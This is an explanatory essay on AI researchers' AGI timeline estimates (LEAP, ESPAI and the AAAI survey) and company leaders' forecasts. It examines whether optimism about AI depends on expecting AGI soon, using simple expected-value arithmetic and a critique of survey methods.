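# Does optimism about AI depend on expecting AGI soon? Timeline estimates and attitudes among AI researchers

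## What do "AGI", "soon" and "optimism" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work. Several AI companies aim to build it, and researchers, executives and forecasters regularly publish estimates of when it will arrive. Their answers range from "it is already here" to the second half of this century and later. People disagree just as widely about whether AI will be good for the world. Commentators often conflate the two questions, using "AI optimist" to mean someone who thinks AGI is close.

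Tristan Greene, writing for the technology news site The Stack in 2025, described a mood of this kind in Silicon Valley but noted that plenty of people are optimistic about AI without expecting it to reach human level within months. His example was Teppo Felin, a professor at Utah State University, who told him that he uses AI models every day and is very optimistic about their potential to uplift humanity. Felin, who regards the models as tools, doubted that human-level AI was imminent because he thought they mimic reasoning they have seen before, and he seemed unconvinced that existing techniques would scale to AGI.

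Felin's doubt is based on the argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) that AI predicts from data, whereas people reason from theories about causes. A person with a causal theory can take an outcome seriously before any data exist for it, then run the experiment that produces the data. The builders of the first aeroplanes did something like this when most of the available evidence came from crashes.

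Some of the evidence in Greene's article is out of date. He reported that the strongest models struggled to reach 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles on which people average 60%. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the next test in the series under standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Felin's doubts about what the architecture can do may turn out to be wrong, but his hope does not depend on them, because it rests on what people can do with AI as a tool.

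### AGI

Nobody has settled what would count as AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) also reports his admission that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

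OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, or at what tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

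It helps to treat AGI as a family of concepts, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, do for the research organisation RAND. The members of the family set very different bars:

- AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical worker.
- AI that equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- AI that can carry out nearly all of AI research by itself.
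- "Transformative" AI, which changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its score on any test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 57%, with the largest gaps in areas like long-term memory.

People disagree about what counts as AGI partly because they confuse the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) explains that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford cared about breadth and announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the idea of AGI, still withholds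 the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. More evidence about the machines will not settle a disagreement like that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

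Forecasters who agree on the definition can also be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when businesses use it widely, and when it visibly changes productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

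The term "AGI" is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the first haze can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but the idea of a cloud was useful when they planned their route. Still, a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. For example, the question of whether AGI will come soon doesn't apply for someone who thinks it arrived in 2023.

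### Timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and is best expressed as a spread of probabilities over many years. Ord's essay, published by Forethought, illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then, because most of the probability is spread over later years. His median, the year by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%, is 2030. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A journalist could accurately report that Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2028, that he expects it in 2030, or that he can't narrow the date to within a quarter of a century.

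Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He kept that median in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, but added "we don't know" and declined to rule out AGI within the next nine months. His forecast overlaps heavily with Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030. Ord puts the chance of AGI in the next five years at about one in five, and Kokotajlo puts it at about one in two. Their definitions also differ slightly. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the pace of science, so it is defined partly by AI's effects.

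The meaning of "soon" has also changed. The policy researcher Helen Toner has noted that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant ten or twenty years, which is roughly what people with "long" timelines say now. Today "soon" usually means within about five years. Greene, however, wrote of months. In his sense, a person who in 2025 expected AGI in 2029 did not expect it soon, and it is not surprising that some such people are optimists. The stronger and more interesting claim is that people can be hopeful about AI while expecting AGI ten or more years from now, or while not expecting present methods to produce it at all. Felin seems to fit that claim, although he named no date.

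### Optimism

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined technology pessimists in his 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* as people who think AGI is impossible, and technology optimists as people who think it can be built and might arrive soon. This definition makes belief in AGI part of what optimism means, which leaves little to investigate about whether the two are related.

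The optimism Clark defined is better called capability optimism, the expectation that AI will quickly become much more capable, whether or not that is good. Outcome optimism is the expectation that AI's effects on people will be more good than bad. Clark distinguished the two in the same speech, calling himself an optimist about the pace of the technology and, separately, about people's ability to make it work for them. He also said he was "deeply afraid".

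Outcome optimism is a judgement that AI will do more good than harm, so an optimist can still expect a good deal of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the experts on a standing panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the panel's next round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. People who don't fear AI are not necessarily optimistic about it either. A writer in the newsletter Slow Boring argues that most people who dismiss talk of AI doom are not really optimists and simply doubt that the technology is very powerful.

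An early or late AGI forecast can go with hope or worry, and people hold all four combinations. Clark expects powerful AI soon and is hopeful on balance. Kokotajlo also leans early but is worried; *AI 2027* describes a company that recklessly sets AI to work on improving itself. Felin is hopeful and doubts that AGI is near. Ord's median forecast is later, and he has spent years working to prevent an AI catastrophe. These labels are coarse, especially Clark's, but they show that a person's timeline does not determine their attitude. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about officials and investors, who may accept the same forecasts but reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

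### Three senses of "depends"

Four people are too few to generalize from, though, and most people who expect AGI early might still be hopeful. Whether optimism "depends" on expecting AGI soon is three questions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Optimism about AI could depend on expecting AGI soon in three senses. In the first, an argument for optimism depends on early AGI if it fails without that premise, which readers can check by reading the argument carefully. In the second, people who give earlier dates also tend to give more hopeful answers, which researchers can test only by asking the same people both questions. In the third, one belief causes the other. Expecting AGI soon might make people hopeful, or hopeful people might persuade themselves that AGI will come soon. A cheerful temperament or a job at an AI company could also produce both beliefs, so the two could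 be correlated in a survey even if neither caused the other. To test for causation, researchers would have to see what happens to one belief when the other changes.

A little arithmetic shows how the first two questions come apart. Let T be the value a person expects from AI short of AGI over some fixed period, p the chance they give to AGI arriving within that period, and G the extra net value they expect if it does. Their overall expectation is then

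V = T + p × G

and they are an outcome optimist if V is above zero. The units are arbitrary. Here are three imaginary people, with the last column showing what becomes of V if p is 0.05.

| Person | T | p | G | V | V at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 100 | 62 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | −100 | −58 | −3 |

Like Felin, A expects a lot from AI as a tool and does not expect AGI soon. Two-thirds of A's optimism comes from T, and V would still be 10 if p were zero. B is far more optimistic, and nearly all of that optimism comes from AGI. If B's p drops to 0.05, V falls by almost nine-tenths, from 62 to 7, but stays positive. C has the same timeline as B but is pessimistic. The same drop in p removes most of C's pessimism, raising V from −58 to −3, and C would become mildly optimistic if p fell below 0.02.

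When a person expects AGI can therefore strongly affect how hopeful they are without changing whether they are hopeful. Optimism strictly requires early AGI only if T is zero or negative and G is positive. For example, someone who thinks that AI short of AGI will do net harm (T = −5) but that AGI would be worth 100 (G = 100) is hopeful only if p is above 0.05.

In a room with equal numbers of Bs and Cs, the average V is 2. In a second room, where people have the same values for T and G but put p at 0.05, the average is again 2. A pollster who compared the rooms would find no link between early dates and average hope, even though every person's view depends on the date. A survey that finds no link therefore cannot show that timelines don't matter to individuals. If most respondents had a positive G, the pollster would find that people who expect AGI earlier tend to be more hopeful, but would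 not learn whether either belief produced the other.

The formula does not count AGI that arrives after the period ends, so a person with a low p may still have high hopes for the longer run. It also reduces a wide range of possible outcomes to one number, G, and two people with the same G may differ greatly in how much they fear the worst outcomes.

The more serious omission is that G may depend on how early AGI arrives. In Forethought's essay, Ord urges governments to hedge against an early arrival because that is when the world would be "least prepared". Suppose B initially gives AGI a 0.05 chance of arriving within the period and values it at 100, so V is 7. New evidence then raises p to 0.6. If B also concludes that such an early arrival would leave no time for safety work or new laws, and lowers G to −20, V falls to −10, and B is no longer an optimist despite expecting AGI much sooner.

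## When do AI researchers expect AGI?

The newest survey estimates of the chance that AGI will arrive within a given period come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions each month for the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts have proved unusually accurate.

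In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance by 2047.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. To outperform the professional, the system has to do better on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. A system that outperformed excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if excellent film editors still did better. Someone could therefore agree with Greg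 Brockman that the AGI era has begun and still answer 2050 to LEAP's question.

The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists, and for the year in which that would happen. This gives forecasters something definite to predict, since researchers have no accepted test for AGI. But it also requires them to predict their colleagues' judgment. An expert who is sure the system will exist in 2045 but expects the panel to take five more years to agree should answer 2050.

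An earlier LEAP question used a similar rule, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had confused forecasts of what panelists would say about a scenario with forecasts of whether the scenario would happen. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report. For example, a forecaster who is certain that progress will land midway between a "slow" and a "rapid" scenario might expect the panel to split evenly between the two without thinking that rapid progress has a 50% chance. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but forecasters are still predicting a vote.

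The median year of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). That puts the unconditional median in about 2057 or 2058.

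These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the median answers on whether and when AGI will arrive, which may belong to different experts. Still, if the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%, the chance within five years must be lower, so the typical LEAP expert does not expect AGI soon.

The same experts expect a great deal from AI in the meantime. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at least as high as electricity on forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies' effects on society. That 70% was split evenly between AI being the technology of the century, as electricity was, and AI having a bigger effect, like agriculture or the rise of humans. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by 2030, 20 years before the panel's median year for AGI, AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Silver's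 scale measures the size of AI's effects and not whether they are good, but these forecasts show that experts can expect AGI to come late and still expect a lot from AI.

In LEAP's next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about other subjects: major risks in wave 9, and health, wealth and happiness in wave 10, which it reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a separate survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a view about what should happen, so a researcher could hold it with almost any estimate of when AGI will arrive.

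### Ten years of asking researchers

LEAP began only in the summer of 2025. The main source for a longer record is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) gives the full results of the last two rounds.

For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a pilot, it offered some researchers $50 for taking part and others nothing. The paid group responded at a higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%.

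The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only some of the participants. The HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people. Another 774 estimated when labor would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

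Here are the years by which the pooled forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation of labor, 10% | Full automation of labor, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(The main text of the paper has 2136 where its appendix has 2138.)

The 2016 dates were late for their time. According to Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, earlier surveys had given median dates from 2035 to 2050 for something like HLMI. One of the best known was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. Grace thought a change of definition might explain part of the difference. She and her colleagues had rewritten theirs partly because they worried that people had been taking HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues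 surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. This seems to reflect a real shift in opinion rather than a change in the sample. The 2022 survey had covered only two of the six venues surveyed in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 researchers from those two venues and from the other four gave HLMI dates within a few months of each other. They also found a drop of about 12 years when they compared the 2022 and 2023 respondents who had answered an identically worded question.

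It is less clear what the shift was based on. The researchers also estimated when AI would manage narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the 50% dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and the later rounds, the dates for 15 of the 18 original tasks moved later, while the HLMI date stayed about the same and then moved earlier. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on their estimates for the tasks, the two should have moved together more than they did. Many were perhaps reporting a general sense of how the field was going.

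ESPAI's date of 2047 is also earlier than LEAP's 2050, even though HLMI is a much higher bar and would be expected to come later. HLMI covers physical work as well as office work, and the machines have to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP allows them to be up to five times as expensive. LEAP's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, while ESPAI's does not.

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. LEAP's question also requires that a system be on the market and that a majority of the panel acknowledge it, while ESPAI's required only that HLMI be feasible. Because of these differences, the two numbers don't show that experts grew more cautious after 2023. In fact, LEAP experts who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 slightly raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040.

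### How the answers become one date

No one voted for 2047. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. To each person's three points, the team fitted a gamma distribution, one of a family of lopsided curves that start at zero today and can have a long tail into the future. This gave a probability of HLMI for every year, including the years the person had not mentioned. The team then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the pooled forecast for n people is

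F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 5% chance of existing by 2040. The pooled figure is their average, 45%, which none of them gave as an estimate. If the first person lowers their estimate to 60%, the average falls to 35%, but the median (the middle answer) is still 40%. Unlike the median, an average of this kind depends on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

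The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is a fair summary of the whole group's opinion, but it doesn't show that the typical researcher took 2027 seriously. Ten researchers who each gave 10% would produce that figure, but so would one who was certain of HLMI by 2027 and nine who were certain it wouldn't exist by then.

The fitted curves also supply estimates that respondents did not give. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for 40 years was 30%, so the 50% date for someone who gave that answer is extrapolated from the curve, beyond the last year they considered. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, which is wrong for anyone who thinks HLMI might never happen. In the 2023 survey, when people answered "never" to a question about dates, the team entered 100 million years. LEAP handled this better by asking separately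 whether AGI would arrive and when.

The pooled forecast could still be a good one. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not. The team has put the anonymized data online, so other researchers can try different methods on the same answers. AI Impacts published a reanalysis with open code in December 2024.

But individual forecasts varied enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that some ESPAI respondents expected HLMI within a few years and others in hundreds of years. The larger sample in 2023 narrowed the margin of error around the pooled curve, which means the team estimated the average opinion more precisely but does not show that respondents agreed more.

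Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. Grace reported that in 2016 more than half of them thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, 44% still thought so, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

The typical researcher is also unsure of their own answer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expressed. Most of the questions they analysed were not about AGI, but if the same split holds for timelines, settling every disagreement between the experts would remove only about half of the uncertainty about the date.

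### How the wording changes the date

ESPAI's most striking result may be the gap between two of its forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while the forecast for full automation of labor reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come before HLMI or at about the same time.

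The gap has appeared in all three rounds. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median respondent asked directly about HLMI gave it a 10% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave full automation a 0.01% chance. The team randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The full-automation question came after respondents had considered four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it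 harder to imagine machines doing all of them.

The occupations that the AI researchers named fit this explanation. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, the kind of work they know best, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own field, but they would also know more about its difficulties than about those of nursing or management.

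The near-term forecasts contain a similar contradiction. According to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, while the median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. The first figure is a pooled average and the second a median, so they are not strictly comparable. But HLMI would have to be able to do AI research, so one would expect the second figure to be at least as high as the first.

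The other framing effect, which is harder to explain away, comes from asking for years or for probabilities. ESPAI asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, and the other half for the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 or 40 years. A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both versions. In 2023, respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or 2057. The headline 2047 falls between the two because it averages answers to both versions.

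Answers in the 2016 survey also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of AGI gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of AGI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and her colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier when they tested the questions on online workers, so it is not unique to AI researchers.

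The survey's dates are therefore weak evidence about the decade in which AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues concede that when small changes in wording move the answers so much, even the averages are not an accurate guide. The survey is still fairly robust evidence that most researchers in 2023 did not expect AGI soon. The earliest 50% date that any version of the question produced for human-level performance at everything was 2040, 17 years away.

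Differences in wording also do not cancel out the change over time. Even the later of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

The team also estimated a timeline without asking respondents for a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need 20 years for the whole distance at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question than to the 93 years for full automation of labor.

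The method assumes that progress is constant, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. For that reason, 19 years is probably too long. But it is unclear how many areas have to reach human level before AI can do everything, and the slowest area could take much longer than the median one.

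These estimates are all three years old now. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that AI experts underestimated progress over the most recent 18 months, so researchers might well give earlier dates if ESPAI were repeated.

### Who answered

The average estimate also depends on who answers the survey. In all three rounds of ESPAI, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2016, Grace reported that the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. Seniority does not seem to explain the gap, since neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates.

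The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who took part might also have differed from those who ignored the email. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described links between the survey and effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. It also criticised how the survey framed its question about extinction. Critics of the movement argue that speculating about such futures distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research.

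These criticisms are mainly about the survey's questions on risk. For the dates, the corresponding worry is that people who think a lot about AGI, and perhaps expect it early, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this had much effect:

- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. (The emails did link to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more.)
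- They compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Most such characteristics had no significant association with people's answers about HLMI.
- Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

Fewer than one in ten of the respondents behind the 2047 date had thought a great deal about the question before the survey. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means the date mostly reflects the views of people who had given the question less thought. Respondents were paid $50, and the median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

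People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people who had studied there gave earlier dates. The survey's average date may therefore be slightly too late. Of the HLMI respondents with a listed region of study, about 39% had studied in Asia. If that share should have been 46%, and if the Asian group's dates were 11 years earlier, correcting the balance would make the average date less than a year earlier, a far smaller effect than that of question wording. This calculation treats living in Asia and having studied there as the same thing, but a more careful one would be unlikely to show a large bias.

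The effect of having few people from industry is harder to assess. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, and they have a stake in those systems' success. ESPAI found no sign that such differences changed the dates much, but a survey of researchers who publish provides little evidence about the few people who run the leading laboratories. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

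### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The reasons Voss mentions are diminishing returns from hardware and from high-quality training data. This result often comes up in arguments about timelines, although it contains no date.

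The respondents were judging whether scaling up today's models would lead to AGI, so the 76% figure doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers think AGI is a long way off. A researcher in the 76% might think that larger versions of today's models will never have a proper long-term memory, but have a short timeline because she expects somebody to invent one by 2029. Someone in the minority could have a long timeline if he thinks that scaling would work in principle but that the necessary money and electricity won't be available until 2060. To estimate a date from the 76%, one would need to know how soon each respondent expected a better method, and how long it would take to build AGI with it.

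ESPAI provides weak evidence that researchers expect new methods to matter. Grace and colleagues asked, for each of five inputs, how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of that input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, but that all five inputs, including better algorithms, had contributed substantially. The answers are noisy, and so many people chose exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings. Still, if algorithms keep improving, future AI progress will not come only from scaling what existed in March 2025.

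The word "scaling" has also become ambiguous. In November 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that the latest report from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI found that scaling was hitting limits. A few weeks earlier, Todd had listed four drivers of recent progress and judged that all were still working: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Someone who uses "scaling" to mean only the first could agree that it is hitting limits and still expect rapid progress from the other three.

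Teppo Felin shares his doubt about existing techniques with most respondents to the AAAI survey. A researcher could have the same doubt and still expect AGI by 2030 if she thought the missing technique would be found soon.

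## What dates do company leaders and forecasters give?

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly name dates between now and 2030, about twenty years before the LEAP experts' median of 2050. They rarely attach a probability, and they are often talking about different milestones.

### Company leaders

Sam Altman's most specific recent date comes from August 2026, when Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. According to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), Altman estimated that the company would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. Altman was predicting an announcement, and OpenAI decides when to make it, so someone who rejects OpenAI's definitions of AGI could still think the forecast was good.

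Altman's idea of AGI doesn't seem to include physical work. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said on a podcast in July that he thought AGI was very close but expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years. He had been more cautious in late 2025, when Fortune reported him saying he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. On another podcast, released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) noted that he gave no date for it.

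OpenAI also has a company target, which is more specific. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend) under human supervision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given the same two dates in autumn 2025, according to The Information, so the target has not moved in a year. OpenAI could reach this goal well before AGI, because an automated AI researcher need not be able to do other jobs, such as a lawyer's.

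Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. Some of that change is just the passing of time. Three to five years from early 2026 is 2029 to 2031, while two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029, so the early end of his range moved a few months earlier and the late end more than a year earlier.

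Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and as having no body but being able to operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. At Davos in January 2025, he forecast that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything by early 2027 or 2028. Kanchwala compared this forecast with Hassabis's but warned that their definitions differ. A year later, Amodei and Hassabis discussed the subject at Davos in a session that the World Economic Forum published as *The Day After AGI*. The moderator reminded Amodei that he had expected a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that he didn't think this prediction would turn out to be far off.

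Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also said at Davos that week that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He thought it would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, but he did not say how to measure either milestone.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

None of these leaders has published a calculation for their dates. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published a model in which anyone can change the numbers and see how the date changes.

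AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts are for a later milestone, an expert-level AI called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

Until the summer of 2026, the model reached a date for the Automated Coder roughly as follows:

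1. It starts with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%. This length is the AI's time horizon.
2. The forecasters estimate how quickly the time horizon is doubling.
3. They choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder.
4. They convert that horizon into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and project how fast companies will add to it.
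5. They include the help that AI gives to AI research, so that progress speeds up as the systems improve.

A simplified version shows how much the second and third steps matter. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks with 80% success, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, the horizon has to double about 12.6 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 69 months. If one working year is enough and the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 11 doublings and 44 months, which is about two years sooner.

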